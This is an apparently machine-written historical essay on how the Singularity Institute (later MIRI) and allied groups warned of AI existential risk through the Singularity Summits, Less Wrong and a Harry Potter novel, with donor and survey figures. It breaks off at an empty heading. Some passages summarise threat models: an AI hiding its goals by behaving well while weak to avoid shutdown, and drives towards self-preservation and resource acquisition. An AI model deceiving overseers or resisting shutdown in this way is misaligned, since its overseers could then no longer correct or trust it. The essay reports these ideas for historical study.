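# How early organisations warned of existential risk from AI, and what their outreach achieved

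## The organisations and the warning they wanted heard

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically damage humanity's long-term potential. It is one kind of global catastrophic risk, a wider class that covers any danger of serious worldwide harm, including disasters from which humanity would recover. Scientists had speculated about machines outgrowing human control since the mid-twentieth century. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine clever enough to design still cleverer ones, and in April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun, called in *Wired* magazine for limits on such technologies. Between 2000 and about 2017, a handful of small non-profits and university institutes tried to persuade researchers, donors and the public that the danger was real.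 Much of their work was outreach, which aims to make people aware of a problem or win their support, as distinct from research on the problem itself.

The oldest of these organisations was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in July 2000 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in early 2013, when it turned from public outreach to mathematical research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In 2012 people close to the Singularity Institute, including Anna Salamon and Julia Galef, started the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in Berkeley, California, to run workshops on clear thinking. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk usually gives 2012 as its founding year, though *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the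 field, puts the launch in 2013. According to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, co-founded the Cambridge centre and then, in 2014, the Future of Life Institute. Two smaller organisations, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Lifeboat Foundation, dealt with AI as one danger among many.

### An institute founded to speed AI up

MIRI now says that the Singularity Institute, which became known for warning of the dangers of AI, was founded to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The "singularity" in its name was a supposed point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes hard to predict, though writers used the word in several senses. In 1996, as a teenager, Yudkowsky had come across the related hypothesis of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI able to improve itself would quickly become far more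 capable than humans. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, an autobiographical essay on the website Read the Sequences, he recalled knowing at once that he would spend his life bringing it about. He also took it for granted that a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human performance in nearly every field, would be good. He had built his own ethics by thinking, and he was sure that a better thinker would have better ethics.

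*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed to build a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Yudkowsky was already worried about extinction, but from nanotechnology, and he thought AI had to arrive first to prevent it. The plan called for a non-profit institute and set out what each audience should hear, with the full message going to programmers and internet tycoons. It expected most of the money to come eventually from Silicon Valley millionaires, because even charities that ask for small gifts typically get 80% of their funding from a few large donors. It also advised supporters to oppose regulation of AI and to evade it if it passed. Much of the later outreach was already in the plan, including the institute, the technical audience and the rich patrons, though there was not yet a warning about AI to spread.

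Yudkowsky believed that a superintelligence would discover what was right, if anything was. His doubt began as a technicality. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalled asking himself in 2000 what would happen if nothing was right. He noticed that some people might still prefer the AI not to kill them, presumably including Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute. So he started work on a fallback, a way of writing a morality into the machine. This became "Friendly AI", the Institute's name for advanced AI whose goals are reliably good for humans. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a long technical document on the subject.

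At first the new idea changed surprisingly little. By his account in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he gave up the open-source project but still planned to start programming as soon as the Institute had enough money. The Institute launched a programming language, Flare, in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

Yudkowsky wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he abandoned his old view because of a more abstract idea of intelligence. He had been comparing human thought with natural selection, and then, for a science-fiction story, he invented a physical effect that forces a given outcome with no mind involved. All three steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities, and he called anything that does so an optimisation process. The outcome it steers towards depends on its utility function, the part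 of the system that ranks outcomes, which can hold any ranking. An intelligent system therefore need not be kind. He concluded that his own 1997 design would have wiped out humanity while converting everything in reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an essay of September 2008, he dated this realisation to late 2002 and said that he then decided to stop and admit that he was not ready to write code.

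He wrote these recollections some six years after the events, and he was drawing a moral from them. He warned that he was unsure of the order and even the years, and a reader who remembered the period placed most of the change about a year earlier. The direction of the change is not in doubt, but it was more about how to build the machine than whether to build it. In its tax filings for 2000 to 2006, the Institute said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

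### The argument, step by step

By 2010 the Institute had a short version of the warning for people new to the subject. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) start from the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can do, is possible and might arrive within decades. They gave no date, and conceded that AI's pioneers had badly underestimated the difficulty at the Dartmouth conference of 1956 and that nobody could be confident of human-level AI in the next few decades. But they thought better algorithms, bigger datasets and rising industrial spending made it impossible to rule out, and that the stakes were high enough to justify planning for a real possibility.

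The next step in the argument concerns speed. An AI that can do AI research can improve itself, and the improved version can do the research better. Diminishing returns work against this, since researchers find the easy improvements first. Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that the resulting rate of improvement is hard to estimate but expected it to be high. If software was the bottleneck, then by the time someone solved it there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies. Humans are also only the first species clever enough to build a civilisation, and there is no reason to think evolution stopped near the upper limit of intelligence. These considerations favour an intelligence explosion, but no model or measurement supports them, and this step relied on judgement more than any other.

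The third claim is that such an AI's goals may differ from ours. Yudkowsky and colleagues took care to distinguish this concern from the robot rebellions in films. The AI they had in mind could threaten humans without resenting them, because almost any goal takes energy and materials that humans need to live. Such an AI might also behave well while it was weak, because its makers would otherwise shut it down before it achieved its goal, so early good behaviour would be poor evidence of safety. A reader of Yudkowsky's essays, writing as Roko, objected that a mind need not maximise a fixed goal, and that committing to build one that did would be dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that he did not think humans were such maximisers either, but he stood by the general insight. The objection has some force, because the danger is clearest for an agent that pursues one goal without limit.

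The fourth step in the argument is that giving an AI the right goal is hard. Human values are complicated, and people cannot work them out by introspection. Values also change, and in the paper's example, an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring slavery back. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that an AI might have to learn values by studying people, and they hoped that good values, once in place, would last. They reasoned that an AI should refuse to rewrite its own goals for the worse, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill. But an AI with bad goals would have the same reason to guard them, so the first attempt matters a great deal.

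On this view, work should therefore begin well before anyone knows how to build AGI. The paper grants that risk reduction will become easier to study as the technology gets closer, so it recommends work whose benefits compound: theory of self-modifying systems with stable goals, research on emulating human brains, models of how AI might develop, and better forecasting and international cooperation. It dismisses a restrictive global treaty as hard to enforce because countries would stand to gain from AI. MIRI has since reversed its position on this and now calls for a halt to AI development until someone has solved the problem.

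In the comments under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind in 2010, made the sharpest early objection to starting with theory. He wrote that someone who works on safety without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things, and that since safety will take longer than building the first powerful AGI, anyone who insists on solving safety first is unlikely to build AGI first. Another commenter replied that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Both points seem right, and a person who accepted every step of the warning could decide either to study the problem from outside or to join the race and try to run it more carefully.

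### Mailing lists, few allies and a handful of donors

The first people to hear these warnings were mostly transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. *The Plan to Singularity* went out on three mailing lists, and from February 2000 another list, SL4, was devoted to the subject. The Institute sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference in 2004 and 2005. It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and that year gave talks at Stanford and at a conference on life extension. The transhumanist audience was friendly but narrow, and the Institute's ties to it did little to help its standing with academics.

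In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the Institute. Karnofsky accepted that AI posed an existential risk, but pointed out that many impressive people spoke at the Institute's conferences while few endorsed its mission, and that those best placed to judge its arguments mostly ignored them. What publications the Institute had were in philosophy. The staff named two leading endorsers, both businessmen: Tallinn, who had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and found none, and Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known thinker, never attended college and had no credentials to lend it. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* described his prose as having both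 the arrogance and the charm of the self-taught.

The Institute raised little money, and it came from a few donors. Thiel first appears as a major backer in the winter of 2005–06, when he led a drive that matched gifts up to $100,000. For *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a supporter with no ties to the Institute went through its tax filings and found that three people gave a total of $323,000 in 2007, including $125,000 from Thiel. This surprised the supporter, who had expected a broad base of small donors. The filings also showed a theft of $118,803 in 2009, a heavy loss for an organisation with less than a year's expenses in reserve.

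In early 2011 the staff estimated expenses at about $500,000 a year, against income of $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year. Thiel had given $250,000 of that income, between a third and a half. Four full-time employees earned from $36,000 to about $80,000 each, and a residential fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month. (For comparison, the Future of Life Institute had revenue of $21.3 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*.) MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists lifetime gifts, as of April 2026, of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation and $1,631,447 from Tallinn. For most of this period, then, gaining or losing a single donor could affect the budget more than public opinion could.

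### How outreach was supposed to make AI safer

The Institute hoped its conferences and essays would make AI safer indirectly, by attracting recruits and money for research that would lead to safer AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues said that the Institute was too small to do the research it wanted, and that it aimed to "seed" this research through conferences, visiting fellows and papers. In the 2011 interview, the staff used the word "evangelism" for getting more people interested, and described it as groundwork for a team that would one day build a Friendly AI, at a cost of perhaps several million dollars a year. They sought academic publication largely for the prestige. Part of this work was later called movement building, which means outreach to gather a lasting body of supporters, donors and workers. By October 2013, Yudkowsky wanted to leave the growth of the community to CFAR as far as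 possible and concentrate on finding researchers, funding them and holding workshops, according to a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013).

Each link could fail. Interested people might give nothing, funded researchers might find nothing useful, and AI companies might not adopt what they did find. Outreach could also backfire, because a person convinced that AGI is possible and momentous may decide to build it. The Institute's staff recognised one form of this danger. They told Karnofsky that they were wary of patents and commercial products because knowledge of how to build AGI could work directly against their mission. Yet in the same conversation they cited the hiring of a friend of the community by Google's AGI team as a sign of outside validation.

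Judging this outreach requires separating outputs, which are what an organisation produces, such as talks, papers or attendees, from outcomes, which are the changes they cause. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the activity. Suppose 800 people attend a conference and one of them afterwards gives $10,000 to safety research. The attendance is an output and the gift looks like an outcome. But if that donor would have read the same ideas online and given $6,000 anyway, the conference increased the gift by $4,000.

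Records from the period rarely allow the last calculation. According to the 2011 examination of the tax filings, the Institute's annual conference was a success, though success was hard to evaluate because so many of a conference's benefits come later. The examination cited attendance, press coverage and the fact that the event had begun to pay for itself, but included no estimate of how many donors or researchers would have turned up without it.

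## The Singularity Summit, 2006–2012

The Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, was its main attempt to reach people outside its own circle. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the Institute founded it in 2006 with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil, then the best-known advocate of the singularity, expected machines to pass for human by 2029 and was optimistic about what would follow. The Institute was much less optimistic, but it needed speakers like Kurzweil to draw an audience, and in most years only a few talks were about the dangers of AI.

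### From a free day at Stanford to a $498 weekend

The first Summit took place on 13 May 2006 in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium, and admission was free. Yudkowsky forwarded the press release to a transhumanist mailing list (*Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, 2006). It named the university's Symbolic Systems Program as host and listed six co-sponsors, including the Institute, Thiel's hedge fund, Kurzweil's website and a student transhumanist group. A page on the events site Upcoming (2006) listed around 1,800 seats. The conference was full and had a waiting list two days beforehand, according to Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit at Stanford this Saturday* (2006).

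The Institute cared about the Stanford name. When the life extension blog Fight Aging! called the Institute the principal force behind the event, in a post titled *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, the Institute's executive director, Tyler Emerson, replied that it was a Stanford event which the Institute was co-sponsoring. A reader, Kip Werking, then asked why people who dreaded the singularity were working so hard to bring it about, and quoted the Institute's website, which still gave its purpose as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Emerson replied that the real aim was to find out whether Friendly AI was feasible and, if so, to build it. He admitted that some of the website was four or five years out of date. Someone who looked up the Institute before the first Summit could therefore easily have come away with the opposite of its message.

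In September 2007 the Summit, titled "AI and the Future of Humanity", moved to the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco and grew to two days. In a preview for the *San Francisco Chronicle*, *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, Abate (2007) expected more than 700 people and described Thiel as a principal backer. In a report for *Reason*, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Bailey (2007) put the turnout at about 600. The event cost $101,577, according to *SIAI*'s review of the Institute's tax filings.

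The Institute began charging for entry and taking sponsors in 2008, when the Summit was in San Jose. About 500 people came, fewer than the year before, perhaps partly because of the new fee. In October 2009 the Summit moved to New York, where more than 800 people filled the 92nd Street Y. A weekend ticket cost $498, Myers (2009) reported in *Machine Intelligence* for *Forbes*. The conference then alternated between the coasts, with the Bay Area in 2010, New York in 2011 and San Francisco in 2012. The Singularity Institute's August 2011 *Strategic Plan* put the usual attendance at about 1,000. These attendance figures are estimates by organisers and reporters, but they consistently show that the Summit drew hundreds of people every year and grew despite a steep ticket price.

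### A few warnings among many talks

The Institute saw the Summit as a way to reach more people with its message, raise money and occasionally find a researcher. Well-known speakers drew the audience and the press, and as the *Strategic Plan* noted, each year's prestigious names made it easier to recruit the next. The advertising also relied on them. The press release *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) offered participants talks from researchers and a chance to network with business leaders.

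The famous speakers mostly talked about their own work. At the 2006 summit, held at Stanford, the novelist Cory Doctorow spoke on how fights over copyright threaten technological progress, and Sebastian Thrun, who ran the university's AI laboratory, described the robot car that had won a race across the desert the year before. The environmental writer Bill McKibben appeared from Maine as a life-size three-dimensional video image. Bostrom's talk on AI and existential risks and Yudkowsky's on the intelligence explosion were two of about a dozen talks.

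*Singularity Summit 2009* (Ross, 2009) reproduces the full programme of that year's summit in New York, which had 29 items including the introduction. Going by their titles and attendees' reports, three were plainly about danger from AI. Salamon gave two of these and Yudkowsky one, and both were on the Institute's staff. The rest covered quantum computing, DNA, driverless cars, the neuroscience of consciousness, ageing, macroeconomics and much else.

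The philosopher David Chalmers gave a talk with a neutral-sounding title, "Simulation and the Singularity". But according to a *Popular Science* report by Stuart Fox, which Ross reprinted in edited form, Chalmers proposed evolving AIs inside a sealed virtual world so that they could not learn about humans too early and escape. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI, spoke on making it beneficial. Counting both talks brings the total to five out of 29, or about a sixth of the programme.

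MIRI's lists of talks allow the same rough count for the other years. The counts include panels and introductions, and the lists may be incomplete.

| Year | Items listed | Plainly about danger from AI, or how to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 15 | 2 (Bostrom, Yudkowsky) |
| 2007 | 25 | 3 (J. Storrs Hall, Stephen Omohundro, Yudkowsky) |
| 2008 | 15 | 0 |
| 2009 | 29 | 3 (Salamon twice, Yudkowsky) |
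| 2010 | 21 | 1 (David Hanson) |
| 2011 | 24 | 1 (Yudkowsky) |
| 2012 | 17 | 1 (Luke Muehlhauser) |

That makes 11 items out of 146, or about one in thirteen. A broader count could double the figure, but it would still be a small share of the programme. The numbers are too small to establish a trend, but the last three Summits had only one such talk each, when the conference was drawing its largest audiences.

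In 2009 the Institute gave Salamon both the opening and the closing talk. In Fox's summary, Salamon opened with the Institute's usual argument about an AI with goals unlike ours, and urged people to start now on building helpful aims into its basic design. In the closing talk, Salamon tried to quantify the stakes. A blogger who covered the weekend for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal on technology and society, reported that Salamon put the risk from AI at 7%, apparently meaning the chance that it would end the world, and the number of lives affected at about 7 billion, which gives an expected loss of 490 million lives. Salamon converted the lives into a sum of money and concluded that people should think hard about the singularity and fund AI research and the Institute. The blogger found the estimates silly and the ending an anticlimax.

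### What reporters and bloggers took home

One visitor to the first Summit planned to blog about it but then could not think of much to say, and wrote it up two months later in *Is the singularity near?* (2006). The visitor most valued the talk by Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and one of the milder sceptics, for its attitude. Hofstadter asked for far more rigorous discussion, and the visitor agreed, not yet seeing much "science" in the ideas. The visitor also reported that K. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer and a fellow speaker, looked bored and did not come back after lunch. The warning did reach the local paper. Yudkowsky said in the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s preview that such machines could be very good or very bad, depending on whether people got them right. The Center for Genetics and Society posted an extract of the preview.

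Bailey's 2007 article was about as good as the Institute could have hoped for. It described the Institute's chief goal correctly in the second paragraph and spent most of its length on how a superintelligent AI might treat people. It reported Omohundro's argument that a self-improving AI would behave like an ideally rational economic agent, with drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, creativity and acquiring resources. The last would make it a dangerous competitor for humans. Hall argued that fixed moral rules would not be enough, since the Code of Hammurabi would be little help with the Enron scandal, and proposed giving machines something like a conscience and opening their source code to inspection. James Hughes, a fellow transhumanist, suggested that perhaps only governments should own such systems, as with nuclear weapons. Bailey doubted that anyone could enforce this and concluded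 that, if no one could, everyone should support the Institute's effort to build a friendly AI first.

Bailey also covered the 2009 Summit. In the edited version that Ross reprinted, he again explained what the Institute was for, and he mentioned Salamon's warning that nobody could control an intelligence explosion once it had started. But most of the piece was about copying human minds into computers, because Anders Sandberg, Randal Koene, Chalmers and Kurzweil had talked about that. The difference from his earlier coverage suggests that Bailey wrote about whatever the speakers discussed, and by 2009 they were discussing many subjects.

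Other reports from New York support this. Koski (2009), in *The Singularity Summit Was Near; It Has Now Come and Gone*, began with thinking computers, immortality and tiny robots made of DNA, and noticed how casually people referred to Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Myers met two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London because the singularity mattered to their long-term investments, and reported that a talk on self-driving cars was a crowd favourite. But Myers's article contained one stark warning, from the Institute's president, Michael Vassar, who said that people after the singularity would be as powerless as jellyfish are now. It also quoted a Berkeley doctoral student in computer science who had not attended and said that none of his colleagues there or elsewhere had ever mentioned the subject.

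The writer for The New Atlantis complained instead that the Summit lacked an overarching message. The organisers had run it like a technical conference, with short, dense talks in quick succession, but the audience belonged to a movement and wanted to discuss its goals. People were happiest in the breaks, when they could crowd around the speakers, and many were frustrated that they could not ask questions. The writer thought the event had an air of celebrity worship. This was a critic's view, but the criticism was partly practical. Anyone who responded to Salamon's appeal would have had little opportunity over the weekend to work through the argument with someone who knew it.

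By 2012, an attendee could take the Summit for a conference about living forever. Hamdan Azhar, a data scientist, described it that way in Mic's *Human Immortality*. In the scene he found most moving, a man in his sixties asked Kurzweil, "Do you think we'll make it?", and Azhar took a few seconds to realise that the man meant immortality. Kurzweil said that they had a very good chance. Azhar's long article about exuberance and progress had only one paragraph on the speech by Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, who said that AGI was unlikely to suit human goals by default and that saving the world would take new mathematics.

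### Money, donors and later work

The Summit at least covered its costs. These rose every year as it grew, but income from tickets and sponsors kept pace, and it first made a surplus in 2010. In February 2011 the staff described it as slightly "revenue-positive" in the interview published by GiveWell (2011), and that August the *Strategic Plan* said it was "beginning to yield a profit". The profit cannot have been large. If all 800 people in New York had paid $498, ticket sales would have reached nearly $400,000, but the Institute's gross receipts from every source in 2009 were only $631,794, so many attendees presumably paid less.

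This was still a good position for a small charity. *SIAI*, a review written by a supporter, argued that if the conference cost the other programmes nothing, any donor it convinced was effectively free. The review estimated that recordings of the talks reached hundreds of thousands of people online. It also expected the publicity to help indirectly by making strange ideas familiar, so that experts who feared ridicule would be readier to work on them. This is plausible, but people can know about the singularity without worrying about it, and the reports from 2009 and 2012 suggest that they were mostly becoming familiar with Kurzweil's version.

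The summits received plenty of publicity. The Associated Press covered the 2007 event in a story that an engineering site reposted as *Techies Ponder Computers Smarter Than Us* (2007), and the *Strategic Plan* listed coverage in *TIME*, NPR, *Scientific American*, *Forbes*, *Wired* and the *New York Times*. Vassar's opening letter in the plan also quoted the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had written in the *New York Times* that singularity ideas had "tremendous currency in Silicon Valley". This was good evidence that influential people were interested, but Lanier was describing the singularity movement as a whole, not the Institute's warning.

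Recruits are harder to count, and the Institute tended to name the same few. The clearest case is Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and board member after the Summit, by the Institute's account, brought him in. Kagan ran the technology company Quixey from 2009 to 2016, according to The Org's *Tomer Kagan*. The *Strategic Plan* also listed Chalmers, Omohundro and the economist James Miller as speakers who had gone on to produce relevant work.

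The Summit's role in this varied from case to case. Chalmers had come across the idea of an intelligence explosion on Yudkowsky's website in 1997 and already thought it important, but he worked out his ideas for his 2009 talk, and a much-discussed paper followed. Omohundro had already developed his argument about drives when he presented it in San Francisco, so the Summit probably spread his work more than it prompted it. Tallinn spoke in 2011 and 2012, but he was already a donor by February 2011, before his first talk.

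### Speakers who did not share the warning

In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that he doubted the Institute was a good use of donors' money but would attend that year's conference to learn more, and he encouraged others to go. He remained unconvinced after attending. Supporters had cited Thiel and Kurzweil to him as impressive people who backed the Institute, but Karnofsky (2012) wrote that after watching both speak at Summits, he thought they disagreed with it. Thiel seemed to believe that faster innovation in general was good, which fits badly with the view that AGI will be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think that safety would come from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky suspected that they supported the Institute for the sake of the Summit, or to encourage interest in ambitious technology. He added that a clear public statement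 from either man endorsing the Institute's arguments would change his mind somewhat.

He was surely right about Kurzweil, who told the 2012 audience that humans and AI would fuse into a single civilisation, which hardly suggests that extinction is the default outcome. Thiel's position is less clear. Emerson had written in 2006 that Thiel became involved partly because Yudkowsky's work impressed him, and he funded the Institute as well as the conference. But when Thiel asked the New York audience in 2009 to vote on which of seven scenarios worried them most, the options included killer robots, engineered plagues and the singularity taking too long to happen. Listing delay alongside such dangers suggests that he was at least open to the idea that AI should come sooner.

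Several other speakers did not believe in the singularity or kept their distance from it. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, told the 2008 audience that he felt "like an accidental tourist", according to *Technological Singularity*, a TechNewsWorld column by Sonia Arrison, who spoke at the Summit herself three years later. The psychologist Steven Pinker had said in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason" to expect a singularity, and he did not mention one in his 2012 talk on the decline of violence. Kurzweil spoke next and used Pinker's data as further evidence for his own theory of accelerating progress. The 2010 speakers also included people who were trying to build AGI, among them Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of the new company DeepMind, who met Thiel around the time of that Summit.

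The Institute answered such doubts by saying that the Summit aimed at the mainstream and brought in people who later made significant contributions, whatever the headline speakers thought. In Discover's *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012), a blogger who attended described how this might work. The blogger wrote that many of the volunteers and insiders left for the lobby when Kurzweil came on, partly because they had heard it all before and partly because they did not accept his ideas. Newcomers arrived through Kurzweil's books and talks, and those who stayed and got to know the community found a wider range of opinion. On this account, the talks hardly mattered, and some people skipped them all to spend the weekend in the lobby. The blogger talked to a patient Estonian physicist there for about 20 minutes before learning that he was Tallinn.

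This is a reasonable reply about recruitment. An organisation can recruit a board member at a conference without persuading the keynote speaker, and because the Institute depended on a few large gifts, one such person might justify many talks on genomics. But the reply does not address credibility, which Karnofsky had asked about. Experts who spoke at the Summit lent it their names without endorsing the Institute's views, and an outsider could easily mistake their participation for agreement. Karnofsky later said that he had enjoyed the Summit but that it was not enough to change his view. The reply also overlooks people who did not attend. Most of the public learned of the Summit through the press, and many of them would have read about intelligent people who expected to live forever.

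### The sale to Singularity University

By then the Institute's name had become a problem because it was easy to confuse with Singularity University, a separate organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. The university taught business and government leaders about fast-moving technologies from a campus at a NASA research park in California, and had no part in the Institute's research. Even a notice for the 2010 conference, Xconomy's *The Singularity Summit* (2010), wrongly gave the Institute's founders as Kurzweil and Thiel and its founding date as 2006.

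On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it was buying the Summit, along with the Singularity Institute's name and the singularity.org web address. Muehlhauser said the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000, and that the Institute would change its name to prevent further confusion. Neither side announced the price. The Institute would spend the proceeds on hiring mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, as part of a wider turn from outreach to research. It would still co-produce some later Summits. Singularity University planned to expand the conference around the subjects it already taught, which included energy, medicine, entrepreneurship and design, with AI and robotics sharing a track.

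## Less Wrong and a Harry Potter story as recruiting tools

During the Summit years, Yudkowsky was building a second audience with essays and fiction that were mostly about how to think and only sometimes about AI. The readers of this writing, and the local groups that formed around it, became the rationality community. By 2014, most of MIRI's larger donors seemed to come from that community.

### Why an AI charity taught reasoning

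The idea began as a way to find staff. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers", according to an older version of *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He hoped to attract talent with a book on the theory and practice of rationality.

Muehlhauser gave a further reason in the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*. In the early years Yudkowsky had appealed directly for work on controlling a superintelligence. This attracted people who were interested in future technology but not always good at reasoning. Their replies to his basic arguments were typically like free association. So he started writing for people who wanted to reason better. He would still have to persuade them about AI, but in MIRI's experience they were more likely to do something useful once someone made the case.

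MIRI's staff called the obstacle to persuading newcomers "inferential distance", the gap between what a listener already believes and what the speaker wants to show. The case for worrying about AI takes several steps, and a newcomer may find every one of them strange. A half-hour talk is too short to cover them all, but a long series of essays can explain one step at a time over months. However, a reader who has spent months with one author may accept the last step partly out of trust.

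MIRI's few direct efforts in 2013 fit Muehlhauser's account. Its staff gave general talks on superintelligence at Stanford, Oxford and three technology companies. Muehlhauser guessed from memory that each talk drew 15 to 40 people, and he knew of no results beyond keeping MIRI in touch with existing supporters. Talks to about 50 people at the Effective Altruism Summit did bring in some donations. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good, so that audience was already used to considering unfamiliar causes. The comparison rests on a few small audiences, and Muehlhauser had not expected results so soon, but he still counted the lack of them as some evidence against the other talks.

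### From a shared blog to a serial novel

The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky became one of its main writers. Yudkowsky's posts grew into the Sequences, a long series of essays that he finished in April 2009. They range from probability and the psychology of bias to quantum mechanics and ethics, and some describe how he changed his mind about AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky also debated the intelligence explosion on the blog in November and December 2008, and MIRI later published the debate as an ebook.

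In February 2009 Yudkowsky set up Less Wrong, a community blog where readers could write posts and vote on other people's. By August 2011 it had more than 100,000 unique visitors a month, according to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan*, and local groups in London, New York, Paris, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Washington and more than 20 other places. The visitor figure must include many people who followed a link and never returned, but it was far above the traffic to the Institute's own website, which averaged about 15,000 a month in 2012–13. By June 2010 the site was well enough known for the science-fiction writer Greg Egan to draw on it, and on the Friendly AI project, for characters and ideas in the novel *Zendegi*.

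The Institute's *Strategic Plan* proposed recruiting supporters through the site, keeping it active with new posts, and writing materials to make the local meetings more fun and productive. It also proposed having readers work on research problems, as they had already done in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.

Nobody published a separate budget for this outreach, and the main cost was staff time. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2013) said that it maintained Less Wrong with help from the company Trike Apps, and that its salaried staff had written much of the site's core content. MIRI had spent most of its history on efforts that included community building and rationality training, according to the October 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy.

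*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is a fan fiction novel in which Harry, brought up by a scientist, investigates magic by experiment. Yudkowsky published it online in chapters from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. It was a private project, but he stayed on MIRI's payroll while he took time off from other work to write it. In 2013 MIRI gave more than 2,500 paperback copies of the first 17 chapters to schools, universities and companies.

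Muehlhauser estimated how many readers the paperbacks sent to the novel's website. The paperbacks stop in the middle of chapter 17, so anyone who wanted to read on would go straight to that chapter online. Chapter 17 drew many more visits than the chapters around it, and from the excess he guessed that 100 to 400 people a month were arriving from the paperback. That is a good result for 2,500 copies if the guess is right, but it measures interest in the story, and few of these readers can have gone on to support work on AI.

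### Who the readers were

Less Wrong's reader surveys are the best evidence about this audience. *Survey Results* reported the first, in 2009, and *2011 Survey Results* and *2012 survey results* reported larger ones.

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 166 | 1,090 | 1,195 |
| Men | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Mean age | 27.2 | 27.2 | 27.8 |
| Worked or studied in AI | – | 4% | 3% |
| Came through the Harry Potter novel | – | 18% | 22% |
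| Named AI as the likeliest global catastrophe | – | 16.5% | 13.5% |

The typical respondent was a young man who worked with computers or studied them. In 2011 a third gave computer science as their field and 43% were students, but only 43 people were involved in AI. That was few for an organisation that wanted AI research done, although many of the students had yet to choose a career. The mean age stayed at 27 until 2014. *2022 Survey Results* suggested that people find the site when they are young and later leave it. If so, the Institute was reaching new students every year but losing touch with older readers.

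The novel brought in many readers. Of the 1,090 respondents in 2011, 302 had been reading since the days of Overcoming Bias. Another 259 had come from other blogs, 196 from the novel, 121 through a friend, 96 from a search engine and one from a class at school. Excluding the Overcoming Bias readers, about one in four had arrived through the novel.

These percentages describe people who chose to fill in a long questionnaire. The 2011 respondents amounted to about 1% of the site's monthly visitors, and only 519 of them had definitely posted anything. People who read a few essays, disliked them and left would not appear. The organiser in 2012 also knew people closely involved in the community who had not taken part, some because they went to local meetings and rarely looked at the website. Most of the answers about beliefs in 2011 were within a point or two of those in 2009. The organiser took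 this as a sign that they reflected prevailing opinion, but the same kind of person may have volunteered both times. The surveys have continued, and *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) still called the demographic data "our best view" of who uses the site.

AI ranked second on the readers' list of dangers in 2011, when 194 people named an engineered pandemic as the risk they feared most, 180 named unfriendly AI and 151 named nuclear war. A year later AI had fallen to third, behind engineered pandemics and environmental collapse. Even on a website that MIRI maintained, more than four respondents in five gave a different answer or none. The 2012 result may understate the concern, because the question asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. In 2011 the median guess for the date of the singularity was 2080, and a quarter of those who answered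 put it at 2150 or later. Some of them may have thought AI the greatest danger but expected it to arrive after 2100.

In the 2011 survey, respondents who were more attached to the community were more likely to name AI as the top risk. They also expected the singularity sooner and thought a catastrophe before 2100 more likely. These findings come from one reader's analysis of 822 of the responses, which measured attachment by combining how much of the Sequences people had read, how long they had been around and how many votes their posts had earned. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it cannot show whether the essays persuaded people or whether people who already agreed with Yudkowsky read more of his work.

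### From reader to donor or employee

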